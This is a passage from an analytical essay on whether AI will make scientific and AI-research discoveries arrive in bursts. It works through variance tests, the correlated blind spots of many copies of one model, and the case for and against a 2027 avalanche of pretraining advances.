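Analysts could use monthly counts of discoveries to distinguish a burst from a faster steady flow. If discoveries are independent and arrive at a constant rate, the variance of the monthly count is about equal to its mean. Twelve results in two years would average half a result a month. If six arrived in one month and six in another, the variance would be 2.75, or 5.5 times the mean. A steadily rising rate also raises this ratio, so an analyst would have to remove the trend first.

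An August 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* describes how Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush used public series of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to study whether language models had raised the average rate of discovery. They published before the autumn's proofs, but the same series extended to the end of the year would be a good test of whether discoveries are bunched. Huxiu reports that OpenAI saw transformative abilities in both cybersecurity and mathematics once log-perplexity fell below 0.8. If crossing the same threshold brought these abilities in both fields, their discovery counts should rise together.

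### Copies that make the same bet

A company can run thousands of copies of its best model, but they may not behave like thousands of independent researchers. In the earlier example, twenty independent teams each had a 10% chance of solving a problem within a year, which gave an 88% chance that at least one would succeed. Suppose instead that twenty copies of one model share the same research instincts. Half the time those instincts suit the problem and each copy has a 20% chance. Otherwise no copy has any chance. Each copy still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 49%. Running a thousand copies raises it only to 50%.

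Copies that fail for this reason will fail again next year, so progress has to wait for a new model that approaches the problem differently or for a person to suggest another direction. If the company trains a new model every year and each has an independent 50% chance of suiting the problem, the average wait is about two years, however many copies it runs. Discoveries would arrive soon after model releases, when many problems that were out of reach become solvable at once. Models from other companies might not help much, since developers train them on much of the same text.

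But people still supply much of the variety in research directions. OpenAI wrote in September that people set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide what to scale up. As long as that lasts, AI mostly speeds up projects that people chose, and those projects are about as varied as before. The risk of shared blind spots grows when models begin to choose the directions, which is also when they would speed up discovery the most.

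Cheap AI labour could also add variety by retesting old methods that failed on small models, as DeepSeek's recipe at first did.

### An avalanche in pretraining

Pachocki applies the lesson of mathematics to AI research. overfeed.news reports that OpenAI thinks it could "conceivably" see a similar avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. If that happens, the most bunched discoveries would be in pretraining, a method that many people thought was finished.

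Some evidence supports Pachocki's view. OpenAI's loss curve has already steepened, though perhaps largely because of the backlog gw describes, and Magic made most of its efficiency gains within a few months. METR expected no bottleneck to stop the acceleration at Anthropic. Mowshowitz quotes a METR researcher who says that a very large part of the acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently, and an avalanche in pretraining would consist of such efficiency gains.

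The analogy with mathematics has a serious weakness because pretraining ideas are much more expensive to check than proofs. A proof checker can confirm a proof for very little money, so an AI can try thousands of arguments and keep the one that works. Testing a pretraining idea requires training runs. If AI proposed 1,000 plausible ideas and each needed a test at 1% of full scale, the tests would use as much compute as ten of the largest runs.

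OpenAI's own schedule is another reason to doubt an avalanche in 2027. In September it said it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, and it is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. An avalanche in 2027 would therefore have to come either from the researcher system arriving early or from interns whose supervisors choose what to try. Bot Mutiny reports a similar gap at Anthropic, where METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though researchers there described "signs of life" that suggested it might soon.

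Pachocki's statement is compatible with all of this because he says only "conceivably." The more likely result for 2027 is probably many ordinary improvements to pretraining, found faster and released in large batches because companies still do few full-scale runs.
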